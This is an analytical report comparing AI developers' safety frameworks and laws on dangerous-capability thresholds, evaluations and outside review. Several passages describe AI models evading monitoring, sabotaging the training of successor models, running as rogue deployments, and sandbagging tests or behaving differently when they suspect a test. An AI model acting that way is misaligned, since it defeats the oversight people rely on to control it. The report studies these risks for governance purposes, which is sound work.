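| Loss of control | Heavily relied-on models could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | None; related abilities are research topics | Tiers 2 and 3: expert-level work combined with the ability to evade monitoring | Tracked level: Google cannot rule out that the model significantly undermines human control | Company writes its own tiers | No threshold; covers models that evade control |

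Chemical and biological weapons are the only risk with a threshold in all four company documents. Google's threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats them as a subject for research because, OpenAI says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

Even when two documents cover the same danger, they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. They may differ in how much harm counts, which attackers they assume, what alternatives they compare the model with, or how much certainty they require.

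### How much harm counts

SB 53 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both set their thresholds at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher one, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

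Anthropic gives no figure for known weapons, only "serious potential for catastrophic damages". For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, more than 100,000 times California's figure. Google distinguishes severe harm from merely significant harm, but its thresholds don't quantify either.

The harm figures seem to have had little influence on the capability thresholds. OpenAI's two frameworks describe dangerous help for novices in the same words, although the legal one covers an attack that kills 60 people and the other starts at thousands of deaths. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the harm, the legal framework should have the lower one. OpenAI presumably chose the capability first and added the legal definition of harm later. This fits the Oxford finding that companies rarely explain how likely harm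 becomes once a model has a given capability.

For a risk to qualify under the *Preparedness Framework*, the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that slowly made a population worse at judging evidence could therefore do a great deal of damage without meeting this requirement.

### Who the attacker is

OpenAI and Anthropic classify would-be attackers mainly by training. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. Google classifies attackers by resources, and its threshold applies to those with low to medium resources.

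The thresholds differ in how they treat a malicious biologist with a doctorate and a small budget. If a model made it much easier for this person to produce a known pathogen, Google would count that help towards its threshold, provided the expected harm was large enough. OpenAI's threshold for known threats concerns novices, and the company puts a model that merely "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest tier of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also concerns people with basic training. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes, so it wouldn't apply to this biologist either.

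A good argument for concentrating on novices is that there are far more of them and a model can add more to what they know. But a trained person needs less help to succeed, so a modest improvement could matter more. It would be reassuring if OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they consider helping trained people less urgent.

### What the developer compares the model with

The three companies' baselines for uplift also differ in how widely they apply. Google applies its baseline, a world without generative AI, to all its misuse thresholds, while Anthropic applies its baseline, the AI models of 2023, only to novel weapons. OpenAI applies its baseline, the tools of 2021, to biological and chemical help. It also uses a similar test to decide which risks to track, requiring that nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools and resources of, for example, 2021.

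Old baselines become harder to recreate every year. To measure what novices could do in 2021, a tester must find people willing to work without AI and keep them away from search engines that now include AI-written answers. Some participants will also have learned biology from a chatbot. A 2023 baseline is easier to recreate in one respect, because anyone can still run the models whose weights developers published that year. But the best models of 2023 were mostly closed, and only their owners could supply them.

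### How sure the developer must be

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded in opposite ways to uncertainty about whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI has counted models, including Astra at first, as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic placed the model below the threshold for novel weapons, even though it held this view "with some uncertainty".

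The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because OpenAI says it has taken a cautious approach but doesn't promise to do so every time. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the decision depends on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google writes doubt into one threshold, the tracked level for loss of control. For its critical levels, it sets earlier alert thresholds that prompt closer investigation.

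Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, produced mixed evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

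Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. His question is fair because, although the exercise produced precise numbers, without a stated limit the company can only use them to inform a judgement it makes after seeing them.

### One biological example, six documents

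Suppose a developer tests a new model by asking three groups of 100 people with basic laboratory training to make a harmless substitute for a known toxin. Four people succeed with the tools of 2021 (which include no chatbots), 10 with the best AI models of 2023, and 16 with the new model. The developer estimates that an attack with the real toxin would kill about 200 people. In a separate exercise, a well-funded team of recent PhDs uses the model to design a novel pathogen, and experts rate the feasibility of the best plan 3 out of 10.

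| Document | Known toxin | Novel pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably below the threshold, because 200 deaths seem too few to be catastrophic | Below |
| Preparedness Framework | High by the wording of the threshold, although 200 deaths fall short of "severe harm" | Below Critical |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2 | Below Tier 3 |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Probably the tracked level; the critical level if Google considers the expected harm severe | No separate level |
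| EU Code | Depends on the company's own tiers and safety margin | Depends on the company's own tiers and safety margin |
| SB 53 | No threshold, but an attack of this size meets the legal definition of catastrophic | No threshold; help with such a weapon would count if it could kill more than 50 people |

Google's answer depends on expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The developer therefore also has to estimate how many people will attempt the attack, which the trial can't measure. If ten people tried over a decade, an average of 0.4 would succeed with the tools of 2021 and 1.6 with the new model. The extra 1.2 successful attacks, at 200 deaths each, come to 240 expected deaths. With 100 attempts, the figure would be 2,400. Google might reasonably assign the model to different levels in these two cases, even though the trial results would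 be the same.

The disagreement mostly disappears if we replace the toxin with a contagious pathogen that could kill 100,000 people. The weapon would then have the catastrophic potential described in Anthropic's threshold, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm would fit its capability threshold. Ten attempts would add 120,000 expected deaths, which Google would almost certainly call severe. So the companies broadly agree about pandemics, and the differences between their documents matter most for attacks that kill dozens or hundreds.

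The effect of the baseline also depends on how much certainty a developer requires. Compared with the tools of 2021, the model raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the improvement is almost certainly real. Compared with the models of 2023, the rise is 6 points with a margin of about 9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 15 points. On the 2023 baseline, a developer that requires positive evidence of danger would find that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, while one that has to rule the danger out would still treat the model as having crossed it.

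### Cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control

Hacking is the clearest case of a danger that one leading developer includes in its thresholds and another leaves out. OpenAI has the most detailed thresholds for it, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has none. Anthropic does test its models for hacking ability and restricts public use of that ability. The system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, describes filters on dangerous requests and a deliberately wide safety margin. But the policy does not specify what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to strengthen these restrictions.

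The remaining documents differ over how much of the attack the model must do itself. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in hundreds of hospitals while a gang member approves each step. Google's threshold concerns uplift, so it would cover this case if the expected harm were severe. OpenAI would probably rate the model High for removing a limit on how many attacks a gang can carry out. SB 53's provision on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human oversight, so it would exclude this one because the gang member provides that oversight. This exclusion seems strange, because the gang member's approval does not reduce the harm to the hospitals.

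Among the companies, only Google sets a threshold for manipulation, and it says the threshold may change substantially. It applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. It argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before release, because the danger often comes from a coordinated campaign. Testing a model in one conversation may reveal little about a campaign that uses a thousand fake accounts before an election.

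That argument about evaluation is reasonable, but it leaves OpenAI in an awkward position under the EU Code, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's public summary of its framework for the Code has three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, only a note that its approach is exploratory. The full version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

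Companies disagree about whether thresholds for loss of control should depend on a model's capabilities or on how it is used and what it can access. Anthropic's threshold depends on both. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting independently and deceiving people. The same model might cross the threshold inside Anthropic, where it could influence the training of its successors, but not as a customer's writing assistant. Considering access makes sense because a model can't sabotage something it can't reach. But it also means a company can cross the threshold by using an existing model for a new purpose.

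OpenAI and Google define their thresholds by the model's abilities. A model reaches Google's tracked level if it understands its situation and can get round "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that serious harm to human control is possible. OpenAI's Tier 2 requires a model to be roughly equal to a human expert at long, complex tasks and able to reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that fools a simple monitor but is caught by a careful one could therefore reach Google's level well before OpenAI's. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcome, so a model's escape from control counts only if it could contribute to deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale.

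Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents during its models' hacking tests made it less certain.

### How fast is too fast?

The thresholds for AI research look more comparable because two of them contain numbers. Anthropic illustrates its threshold, a doubled rate of progress, with a company that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a 9-fold improvement overall. Two normal years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so a company that achieves this in one year has doubled its rate. A company moving at *s* times its normal pace improves by a factor of 9 to the power *s* in a year.

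Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the overall rate of progress. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold total, which would take three years at the normal rate. AI would therefore have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much further away. One way to reach it is for a model to bring about a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If progress in Anthropic's illustration were five times as fast, the improvement in a year would be 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold. Google's lower threshold has no number, only the phrase "substantially accelerating".

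Suppose a company used to improve 9-fold a year, managed 50-fold last year and expects 100-fold next year. Last year it progressed at about 1.8 times its earlier pace, and next year it should reach about 2.1 times. A step that once took 20 weeks took about 11 last year and should take a little under 10 next year.

| Threshold | Pace required | Has the company crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's doubled rate | Twice the normal pace, observed or expected | Yes, on next year's forecast, if AI plausibly accounts for much of the change and further acceleration seems likely |
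| OpenAI's Critical | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | No |
| Google's acceleration level | Substantially above historical rates, as a result of using AI | Unclear, because 1.8 may or may not be substantial |
| EU Code and SB 53 | No pace specified | No threshold to cross |

Anthropic's threshold would usually be reached first, but not always, because the two companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with the 2024 pace. Anthropic compares it with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. If extra computing power alone had tripled a company's pace since 2024, Anthropic's threshold would be six times the 2024 pace, while OpenAI's would be five times.

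Anthropic and Google also have thresholds for models that could replace researchers altogether, but they set different limits on cost. If a company spends $200 million a year on its researchers and a model could do all their work for $600 million, the model would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows it to cost up to five times as much as the researchers. It probably would not meet Google's, which requires "approximately comparable" costs. Anthropic's looser limit seems wiser, because a company in a close race might willingly pay three times as much for a model that can work all night.

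### Anthropic's November determination

Anthropic crossed its threshold much as the company in the example did. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace that the company could attribute to AI. By early November, Anthropic was warning in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models", in the words of the amended prospectus quoted by Zinner.

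This is consistent with Anthropic's judgement a day earlier that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, since the system card covers only that model and the prospectus describes where the company is heading. Mythos 5.2 was also not close to meeting the threshold by replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR made those observations in September, before finishing a much larger investigation.

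That investigation found that progress had already accelerated considerably. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, that range means a 17-fold to 729-fold improvement in a year, so an estimate of about two doesn't by itself establish that the pace has doubled.

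In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's public findings as showing, without forecasts, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. Their reading is plausible, but part of the answer depends on the baseline. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that its faster progress in 2025 came from causes other than AI. If that faster progress belongs in the baseline, the acceleration looks smaller. For example, if a company's pace rose from 1 to 1.3 without AI and then to 2 with it, the total pace doubled, but AI increased it by only about half.

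The best reason for letting a forecast count toward a threshold is that benchmarks show faster progress only months after the research behind it. Anthropic's prospectus says the company previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A threshold that depended only on observed results could therefore take effect after the most important decisions had been made.

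But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. The prospectus doesn't name the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or the date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic used its forecast to declare a threshold met, against its immediate commercial interest, but another company could use an equally private forecast to declare that a threshold was still far off.

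Outsiders would also find it hard to check Google's acceleration level. Google may judge it using information about its own progress at speeding up AI research, as well as tests of its models. Its framework has no number for "substantially", so even an outsider who saw that information could not tell for certain whether the company had crossed the threshold.

Given Anthropic's evidence, OpenAI would have concluded that progress was well short of a fivefold pace. Google would have had no reason to act on a forecast, because its wording refers to acceleration that has already happened.

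### Where the companies agree

Leading developers can compare their methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Google lists the Forum's technical reports among the work that informed its framework, and OpenAI names the Forum as one source of outside feedback on which risks matter. This shared work probably helps explain why the frameworks have similar structures.

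Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all define thresholds by what a model can do or help someone do. None of them measures danger by the amount of computation used in training, which the EU and American laws use to decide which models they cover. All three worry about people with limited means or training getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and all three have a threshold for AI that takes over AI research. Each uses several kinds of evidence, such as automated tests and expert opinion, because no benchmark matches a threshold exactly.

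This is more agreement than the different wording suggests, and it should make a common standard easier to write. But companies can share a method and still choose different limits. The Forum's members also all benefit from limits that leave them room to release products, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a threshold is safe than the same agreement among independent experts would be.

### What evidence would settle the differences?

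The dispute over baselines is the easiest to resolve. A tester could run one trial with separate groups using no generative AI, 2023 models, the best models already available and the new model, then publish all the results. Each company could keep its preferred comparison, and readers could see how much the choice of baseline affected the results. This trial would be expensive, but cheaper than several companies each paying for a separate trial whose results can't be compared with the others.

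The same trial could include trained scientists with small budgets as well as novices and well-funded teams. If the scientists gained much more than the novices, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a strong reason to add a threshold for them. Records of attempted attacks would also help, because they show what kinds of people have tried and where they failed.

Experiments can't establish whether 50 deaths or several thousand should count as severe, but research could estimate how much of the total expected harm comes from attacks between those sizes. If that share is very small, the difference between SB 53 and the *Preparedness Framework* hardly matters for safety. If it is large, OpenAI would have to justify leaving those attacks to its other policies.

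Deciding how much certainty to require is partly a choice between the risk of restricting a harmless model and the risk of releasing a dangerous one. Developers could make that choice easier to judge by publishing, before a test, the result that would put a model over the threshold. After a few years, outsiders could count how often each company changed its mind after seeing the score, and how often its caution turned out to be unnecessary.

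For hacking, investigators could record how much of each serious attack a model carried out and how closely a person supervised the model. If supervised attacks do as much damage as autonomous ones, SB 53's condition about human oversight is a mistake. For manipulation, researchers would need to test whether a model changes people's important decisions and whether the change lasts after the conversation ends. Evidence that coordinated campaigns cause nearly all the harm would support OpenAI's preference for monitoring, while a large effect from single conversations would support Google's decision to set a threshold.

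Disagreements about loss of control depend on how well monitoring works. Developers could test this by planting sabotage attempts in their own systems and measuring how many their monitors miss. If simple monitors catch nearly everything, Google's level may be too cautious. If even careful monitors miss many attempts, a developer shouldn't wait for a model to reach OpenAI's Tier 2.

Companies need a common measure of progress in AI research, and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing power. A company could withhold its newest model from a random selection of research projects for a few months and compare their progress with that of its other projects, although it might be reluctant to slow its own work. Anthropic could use its forecast for a less disruptive test. It could give METR its expected rate of progress for 2027 in a sealed document and let METR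 publish the figure a year later. Everyone could then check whether Anthropic was right to declare in November 2026 that the threshold had been met.

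## Evaluation requirements compared

A capability threshold has no effect until somebody tests a model against it. The documents differ over when to test, whether to include models used only internally, how hard testers must try to elicit the capability, whether outsiders take part, and what the public learns.

| Document | When to test or report | Models used only inside the company | Effort to bring out ability | Outside evaluators | What the public sees |
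|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis for much more capable models | Covered if they add significantly to misalignment or automated-research risk | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Compulsory in limited circumstances | Risk Reports, with redactions marked |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Before deployment; lighter checks later | "In some cases" | Treats results as a lower bound | Optional | System cards |
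| Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Before first external release; again after a material change | High-risk uses, for automated research and misalignment | Adds the tools and computing power that later users are likely to have | Where appropriate | Safety reports, such as Gemini 4 Argon's |
| EU Code | Before sale in the EU; lighter tests during development | Covered while in development for the EU market | At least state of the art | Required, with two exceptions | A summary, where necessary |
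| SB 53 | By the release of a new model | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Not specified | Company must describe its use of them | Summary of assessments |
| NIST framework | Before deployment and regularly in operation | Same as any other system | Not specified | Independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system | Nothing required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | At stages the organisation defines | Same as any other system | Not specified | Auditors check the process, not the model | No test results required |

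### Which models, and when

Google carries out its fullest test, a *critical capability assessment*, before it first offers a new model outside the company. A later version needs another one only if it has become materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff judge the change in capability partly from general benchmarks, which could miss a narrow improvement, such as a large gain in virology alone. Google may also run lighter versions of its danger tests, but it doesn't promise to.

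Google runs full assessments only occasionally, so it sets *alert thresholds* below its critical levels. These should be low enough that a model can't reach a critical level unnoticed before the next assessment. In a hypothetical case where a score of 80 on a hacking test is critical and models gain up to 10 points between assessments, the alert threshold should be 70. If models started gaining 15 points, Google would have to lower the threshold to 65 or test more often, and its framework allows both.

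When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan may include changing the alert threshold if Google decides that the model is still far from critical and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense if the test turned out to be easier than expected. But a company could also change the threshold to avoid an awkward result, and outsiders could tell the difference only if it published the old threshold, the new one and its reasons.

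Google may also skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. This exemption is better than it sounds because the people responsible must find the risk acceptable even if the model has already reached a tracked or critical level, and a critical level calls for a safety case.

OpenAI runs a set of evaluations before deployment and decides every six months whether to update the Model Report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models very often could use the second exception repeatedly while customers kept using the old model, although each new model would need its own report.

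Anthropic publishes its main risk reports separately from its model releases. Each Risk Report describes the company's models as they stood on a *coverage date* up to 30 days before publication. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, the full 30 days before. Anthropic adopted this rule to make the reports more thorough, since staff no longer have to include last-minute changes. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

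The EU Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the EU market, plus lighter tests at trigger points during development, such as when training computation reaches a certain amount. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define and document its own methods for checking a system, and NIST recommends regular testing throughout a system's life. Either would be adequate for the hospital with its scan-reading software, but neither specifies when a frontier developer should interrupt a training run to test for dangerous abilities.

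### Models that never leave the company

METR argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release is not enough, because they can be dangerous before then. A thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successors.

Of the company policies, Anthropic's has the most specific rule. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Its Risk Reports must also cover such models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August report covered one unreleased model, called Model 2. But the policy sets no deadline for making the determination that starts the 30 days.

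The policy is also voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. California requires a framework to address risks from internal use, but a company could presumably address them only in general terms.

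OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets round its overseers. Google's requirements for internal deployment depend on the type of danger. It does not require safeguards against misuse there, presumably because it trusts its own staff more than the public. For automated research and misalignment, it also requires an assessment of the remaining risk in high-risk internal deployments. This distinction is sensible because a model that might sabotage AI research would have the most opportunity to do so inside an AI company.

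The EU's rules apply only to models that reach the EU market. The Code covers these models throughout their development, but a company that permanently kept its best model for its own research could probably avoid most of the duties.

Outside assessors can also examine companies' internal use of AI directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than it had in its earlier work. One concern was *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents operate without the company's permission, and METR expected these to become substantially more robust within months. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of internal use, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. The four companies took part voluntarily, and their policies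 don't require them to take part again.

### How hard the tester must try

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model solves 40% of a set of dangerous tasks when the tester simply asks, 55% with good tools, and 70% after further training on similar tasks. Which figure should the developer compare with its threshold?

The EU Code comes closest to requiring the highest one. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include further training, better tools and more computing power for each answer. They must match what the relevant attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Testers need time to fix faulty tests, which can make a model look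 less capable than it is, but this is a long delay for a company trying to release before its competitors.

In 2024, Anthropic replaced its numerical rule, which was set at 1% of computing power, with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 is a promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, which a tester could interpret as a week's work or six months'.

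When Google tests a model, it tries to include the tools and computing power that people will probably combine with it later. Attackers may try harder to get weapons help from a model than Google does in its tests, so Google says these tests must be conservative. But it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with a model, so it may use its own progress as evidence. This is reasonable if its researchers have used the model for months, but less so if they are still learning to use it.

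Because OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound, a score of 55% in the example above could show that the model had crossed a 50% threshold, but not that it was below a 60% one. OpenAI also says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them doesn't prove the model has it. For example, a model that knows almost no virology is unlikely to guide someone through making a virus, but a model that answers every exam question may still be no help in a laboratory.

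OpenAI can treat a low score as reassuring only if its safety margin is large enough to cover whatever users discover later. OpenAI says it applies appropriate margins but doesn't specify their size in its public framework.

In its main framework, NIST asks organisations to test AI systems in conditions similar to actual use. This suits a hospital whose staff will use the software roughly as intended. A frontier developer also has to worry about the rare user who spends months trying to make a model do something it shouldn't.

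### Who checks from outside, and what they can publish

The EU Code is the only one of these documents that normally requires independent evaluators to test the model itself. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could become important, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons, and they can't work for every developer at once.

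OpenAI says that it "may solicit" outside help, and Google may involve outsiders where appropriate. Anthropic's rule is more detailed, but the company must arrange a full outside review of a Risk Report only when two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research.
- The redactions leave out so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

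The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and that it should next time.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold makes the first condition harder to interpret. Because the announcement rested on a forecast, the company could argue that it still has no "highly capable" model. However, in its plan for companies that reach this threshold, including itself, Anthropic also promises Risk Reports with at least one disinterested outside reviewer, so the next report, due by mid-February 2027, will probably have one.

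When a full review takes place, the reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review and their managers cannot have family members, romantic partners or housemates who work there. Apart from confidential information, reviewers can publish what they like, including criticism of the company and its redactions.

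The reviews so far have had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for its November investigation of automated research, but could not publish most of its best evidence. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, but it also means that companies will often be least willing to publish the best evidence about their progress.

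Amodei promised in September to go further and give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

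The point about authority is persuasive, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The point about closeness describes METR's conduct so far less well, since METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public. But a system that depends on the character of one nonprofit's staff is fragile, and Gyges is right that financial auditors have to follow stricter rules.

There is also a practical reason to limit access, since every organisation with access to a developer's secrets is another place from which attackers could steal them. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

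Regular reports are useful even when a company writes them itself. Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases in which its protections differed from those it had previously reported. Its August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Without this requirement, the company might have fixed the gap without disclosing it.

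### Pass marks and judgement

A developer can decide in advance that a model scoring above 60% on a certain test has crossed a threshold, or it can make an overall judgement after seeing all the evidence. A fixed cutoff is easy to check and hard to dispute afterwards, but an overall judgement can take account of a broken test, an unexpected ability or something odd that an expert noticed.

Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in October 2024 for three reasons. Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks. They might also restrict a model that was well short of the real danger. And its most accurate tests were changing so often that getting board approval for each set beforehand was impractical. From then on, the company had to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold.

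The new rule was stricter than a fixed test in one respect. If a model scores 59% on a fixed test, below the pass mark, the company need not say anything more. The new rule required the company to explain why 59% was reassuring, but the company also judged whether its own explanation was good enough.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can check such judgements properly. She points out that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could clearly verify or falsify. Even good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to do well on them. She worries that people who talk of "auditing" and "verifying" are assuming a science that doesn't exist yet.

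OpenAI sets performance levels in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, then considers expert opinion, outside tests and the quality of the evaluations before deciding whether it has. This mix of preset levels and judgement seems like the best available approach, because the levels force the company to look more closely and the judgement keeps one bad test from deciding the outcome. It would be better still if OpenAI published the levels, so that others could see when it had overridden them.

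### METR's review of a 16-person survey

METR's work on Anthropic's first Risk Report illustrates what an outsider can and can't check. The report, from February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show that it was safe. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

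The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer participants could choose was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. Five participants initially chose a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

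METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and summaries of the conversations with the five employees. METR also used answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft in April. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one in May.

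METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raised the most serious objection, which was that the survey's answer options were too coarse. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have picked the lowest option. The survey would have looked unanimous, although a 40% chance is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

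METR also thought the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that their responses would help to rule the next safety level in or out, and the key table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries. METR's own trials had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

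METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low if the model couldn't fully replace researchers. It said that AI might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic's current policy covers this possibility with a separate test for acceleration without full replacement.

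METR also found a factual error. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic should have reported 15 answers and one missing. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The error was small, but METR discovered it through private correspondence, and a reader of the public report could not have found it.

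Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. This is awkward for any framework that depends on a judgement before release, because much of the evidence that convinced METR became available only afterwards.

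METR reached a similar conclusion in its October review of the August report's section on misalignment. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low.

### When the model suspects a test

All these requirements depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would in use. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, and this can affect their behaviour.

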